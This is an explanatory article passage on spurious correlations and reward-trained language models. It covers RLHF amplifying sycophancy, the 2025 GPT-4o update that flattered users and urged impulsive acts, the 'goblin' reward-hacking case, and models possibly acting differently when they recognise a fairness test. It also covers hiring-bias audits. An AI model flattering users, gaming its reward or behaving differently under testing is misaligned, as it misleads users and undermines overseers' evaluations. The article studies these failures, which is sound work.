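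A blind test could show whether any of these methods works on unnamed shortcuts. One team would assemble perhaps 20 datasets from medicine, photography and text. Some would contain shortcuts the team had planted, others natural shortcuts it had confirmed with new data, and a few would have none. The team would vary how often each shortcut failed in training and whether networks learned it early or late. Other teams would receive only the inputs and labels. They would commit in advance to a method and a rule for choosing settings, and every method would get the same amount of computation. The baseline would be well-tuned ordinary training, with and without data augmentation.

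The first team would then measure worst-group accuracy on data no one else had seen. If a method beat the baseline on most of the datasets with shortcuts and lost little accuracy on those without, developers could reasonably use it as a precaution. If the special methods helped only after the first team revealed the shortcuts, finding shortcuts would be a more urgent problem than inventing new training methods.

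## Do large language models trained on rewards have the same failures?

Most of the evidence on shortcuts and unequal errors comes from models trained for one task on one labelled dataset. Developers pretrain large language models on far more varied data, which should help, because a correlation that holds on one website will often fail on others. More data also led networks to drop an easy shortcut in the experiments with coloured digits.

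Results from recent models partly support this. The best models answer factual questions much more reliably than the best models of a year ago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white job applicants over otherwise identical Black applicants by 2.12 percentage points, while GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap.

The argument against relying on scale is that developers train a model further after pretraining, before they release it. They use a *reward*, a number that scores each answer, and a reward can be as poor a target as medical cost was for the health program. On this view, broad training may remove some shortcuts, but later training adds others by rewarding answers that merely look good. For example, some rewards favour guessing over abstaining.

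### How people's preferences become a reward

Developers first show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r that fits these choices. In the standard method, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse mathematically, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

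1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing log-loss, with the gap between the two scores as the margin, so a reward model is a kind of classifier and can learn shortcuts like any other. If people often choose longer answers because thorough answers tend to be long, length predicts their choices, and the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself. On mathematical problems, however, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave longer answers markedly lower scores.

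Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, this gives each answer the probability

new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

where β sets how strongly training pushes for reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This step can turn a modest bias among the raters into a large one in the model. Suppose users state a false belief and the original model agrees with them 20% of the time. If raters prefer agreement to a correction in 73% of comparisons, the reward model will score agreement about 1 point higher. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 40% of the time, and with β at 3 it agrees 83% of the time. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter users *sycophancy*.

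The same formula provides an argument for scale, because if a model knows the right answer and rarely agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. A model that agreed only 1% of the time at first would agree about 3% of the time with β at 1, but 17% with β at 3, so knowledge protects a model only if the push for reward is moderate. Shapira and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which sycophancy increased with model size, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that several forms of it grew with capacity across twelve models. In Shapira and colleagues' own experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and optimizing them changed the models' behaviour in every setup tested.

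### Removing one cue can strengthen another

The obvious repair for a reward that favours long answers is to subtract something for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the reward

score from the reward model − λ × (number of tokens)/100

where tokens are the chunks of text that the model processes. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. With λ at zero, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The researchers used four random seeds for each setting, so this is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, at least in one small model.

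Their explanation is that length, confidence and flattery each partly indicate quality and are correlated with one another. Reducing the reward for one of them leads training to rely more on the others. A test on a fixed collection of answers cannot reveal this, because the new reward changes which answers the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can give identical results whether a repair has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or made the model worse. They examined 30 published repairs and found that none came with the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend measuring several features at once in the answers that a model writes after training on the repaired reward.

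### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

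OpenAI trains such updates by having the model write answers, rating them with several reward signals and making the higher-rated answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

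The tests before release mostly looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

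The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI responded to the model's behaviour by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

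The case fits the view that developers choose the wrong target, since approval is a proxy for usefulness. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up data, so the data may have contributed less than the combination of changes.

### Where the goblins came from

In another case, a reward favoured mentions of goblins, which nobody had thought to check for. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a setting that let users give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with the setting as without it.

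The setting's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained some of the mentions of creatures. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI had wanted to reward a playful style, but creature metaphors had become an easy way to get a high score.

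OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training mentions of goblins also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained creatures, the model wrote about creatures more often, and some of its answers became examples for later training. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

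In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training examples that mentioned them. GPT-5.5 had already begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

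The comparison of scores is strong evidence that the reward favoured goblins. The evidence for the feedback loop is more circumstantial, because OpenAI did not describe a training run without the recycled answers. Training on a model's own answers can strengthen some bad habits and weaken others. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained open models to misbehave, then retrained them with seven methods that make a model agree with itself. Most of these methods use the model's own answers as examples. The retraining usually increased sycophancy, such as confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, but it usually reduced cheating on tasks and hardly changed reliance on a spurious correlation planted in restaurant reviews.

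A model can also carry a habit from one context to another without any reward, and the result can be discriminatory. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 acceptable answers in which sex was a reason for a choice, as in animal breeding. They then asked the models questions about people, including some about fairness at work. The share of answers that a judging model rated as misaligned rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, while results on general safety tests barely changed. Reading the training examples one by one would not have revealed the problem, because each was appropriate in its own context.

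### Opposite results in résumé screening

Researchers usually test for discrimination in hiring by giving a model identical résumés under different names. Early results resembled the findings about human employers. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) examined over 2 million emails in which models told applicants whether they had been successful, and found that the models tended to favour white applicants. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases.

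Gao and colleagues repeated one test on 14 models from 2023 to 2026. Each model read 24,024 pairs of applications to real US job advertisements and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of the models. A plus sign means the model favoured white applicants or men.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
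| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Every model from 2024 or later either favoured Black applicants or showed no significant racial gap. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining first overcorrected a bias learned from text and later became more neutral. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023. Larger size may reduce the racial gap, since Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points and the larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant gap, but those two models also differ in release date.

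The most recent test found even less difference between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale. Being first on a list helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference did.

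Models may behave differently when a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented one application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time, and when asked the purpose of such requests, they usually described a test of fairness. These ties do not show that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed the names among applications of varying quality. This careful null result covers only short prompts in which names were the only clue to race and sex, and the ranking tests for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out small penalties.

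Longer prompts can bring back a bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. When they added a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the same models favoured Black applicants and women, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta. Asking for step-by-step reasoning eliminated that gap, but adding the top-10% instruction restored it.

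The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but deleting it made little difference, so the cause remains unclear. The models' written reasoning did not help explain it either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

The results also depend on the question a model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older or smaller models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert. The male version of the résumés received a higher average estimate than the female version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In most of the tests the versions also differed in wording. For example, men were described as "decisive"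 and women as "empathetic". When the researchers used the same wording for both, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter's role, but in only one of four in the expert's. Where that effect was detectable, it explained about a third to three-fifths of the gap.

These studies don't necessarily contradict one another. A model can select women for interviews more often and still suggest lower pay for them. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study in which models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalized them when setting salaries. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Tonneau and colleagues, covering 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of the measured bias also depended on which clue indicated a person's group. It therefore makes little sense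 to call a language model fair or unfair in general, and an employer needs to test the exact prompt, documents and decision it will use.

### False patterns in memory, prompts and images

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which carry out tasks in many steps and often store records of past work. These records can also contain spurious correlations. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent whose records of heating food mention a microwave. A heating task leads the agent to retrieve those records and also makes the microwave the right place to go. But the agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one.

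The paper tested several memory systems with three language models. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks. The last two columns show how often the agent relied on a spurious pattern, first when the records included the common cause behind it, then when they did not.

| Memory system | Tasks completed correctly | Spurious, cause recorded | Spurious, cause missing |
|---|---|---|---|
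| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% |

Memory made the agent better at ordinary tasks but much more likely to rely on spurious correlations. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because the test cases were designed to trigger such correlations and an agent without memory has no misleading records to retrieve. Still, the results show that accuracy on ordinary tasks can rise along with reliance on spurious correlations, and that an agent can pick up these correlations while in use, not only during training.

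A few dozen statements in a prompt can also suggest a false pattern. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used 39 statements to describe two communities of animals. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. People and models then chose a teammate. In a similar task, they chose a company to invest in. In a third, they rated the link between events that might have been coincidental, on a scale where 4 meant "uncertain" and 7 was the highest.

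| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Rating of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.2 |

Newer models did better on the first two tasks overall, though not steadily, and worse on the third. Asking the models to reason step by step helped only partly.

Preferring the larger community may be reasonable, because more evidence makes a good record more trustworthy. Someone who initially treated every rate of good deeds as equally likely would estimate the rate at 19/28, or 68%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 67%, for the smaller. Mai and colleagues also ran a version in which the larger community had 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones. The same calculation then slightly favours the smaller community, 67% to 65%, but GPT-5.2 chose it only 31% of the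 time, which is better evidence of a false pattern.

Vision-language models also learn associations that nobody planned. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, searched for them by ranking a collection of images by how well each matched a word, then using a captioning model to list what the images contained. For each item, such as a smile, they calculated

share of top-ranked images with the item − share of all images with the item

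A model called AIMv2 retrieved too many photographs of smiling people when it searched a set of face photographs for the word "good". For the word "person", its results over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and Asian men by 16.9. Across several models, the researchers could compare 15 associations with those in a second collection of faces, and 14 were in the same direction in both.

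The captions contain errors, but if the captioner detects smiles in 80% of smiling faces and wrongly reports them in 10% of other faces, the measured difference is on average 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 times the true one, so its direction is right. This assumes that the captioner makes the same errors on the top-ranked images as on the rest. Unlike most of the training methods for removing shortcuts, this method can find associations that developers did not suspect. AIMv2 and the other models in the study learned to match images with text, without a reward based on human preferences, so the results also show that broad training alone does not prevent spurious associations.

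### What would show that scale removes the problem

Much of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. GPT-3.5, which favored white applicants and men, is several generations old, as are GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The small open models that Bakman and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues trained help isolate causes but are weak evidence of how often the largest models fail. Among the hiring studies, only Vohra and Ravikiran's focuses on recent models, and it did not include the company details that had made bias reappear in 2025. The goblins are the clearest sign that rewards can still teach a widely used model something its developers did not want.

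Comparing old models with new ones cannot isolate the effect of size, because developers also change the data, the reward and the tests. A better experiment would train one family of models in several sizes on the same text and then with the same reward. In half of the runs, the researchers would alter the preference data so that answers with a harmless quirk, such as a particular metaphor, won more often than their quality deserved. They would measure how often the quirk appeared in the models' own answers before and after reward training, on prompts both like and unlike those used in training. They would also track length, flattery and confidence, in case one bias replaced another.

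If the quirk spread less in larger models optimized equally hard for reward, scale would be reducing the problem. If it spread just as much, developers would have to repair the reward. To test hiring decisions, researchers could give models of every size the same résumés, with and without realistic company details, and ask for both an interview decision and a salary. The gaps would have to shrink with scale in all of these conditions, because researchers have already once judged a model fair when it was fair only on the shortest prompt.
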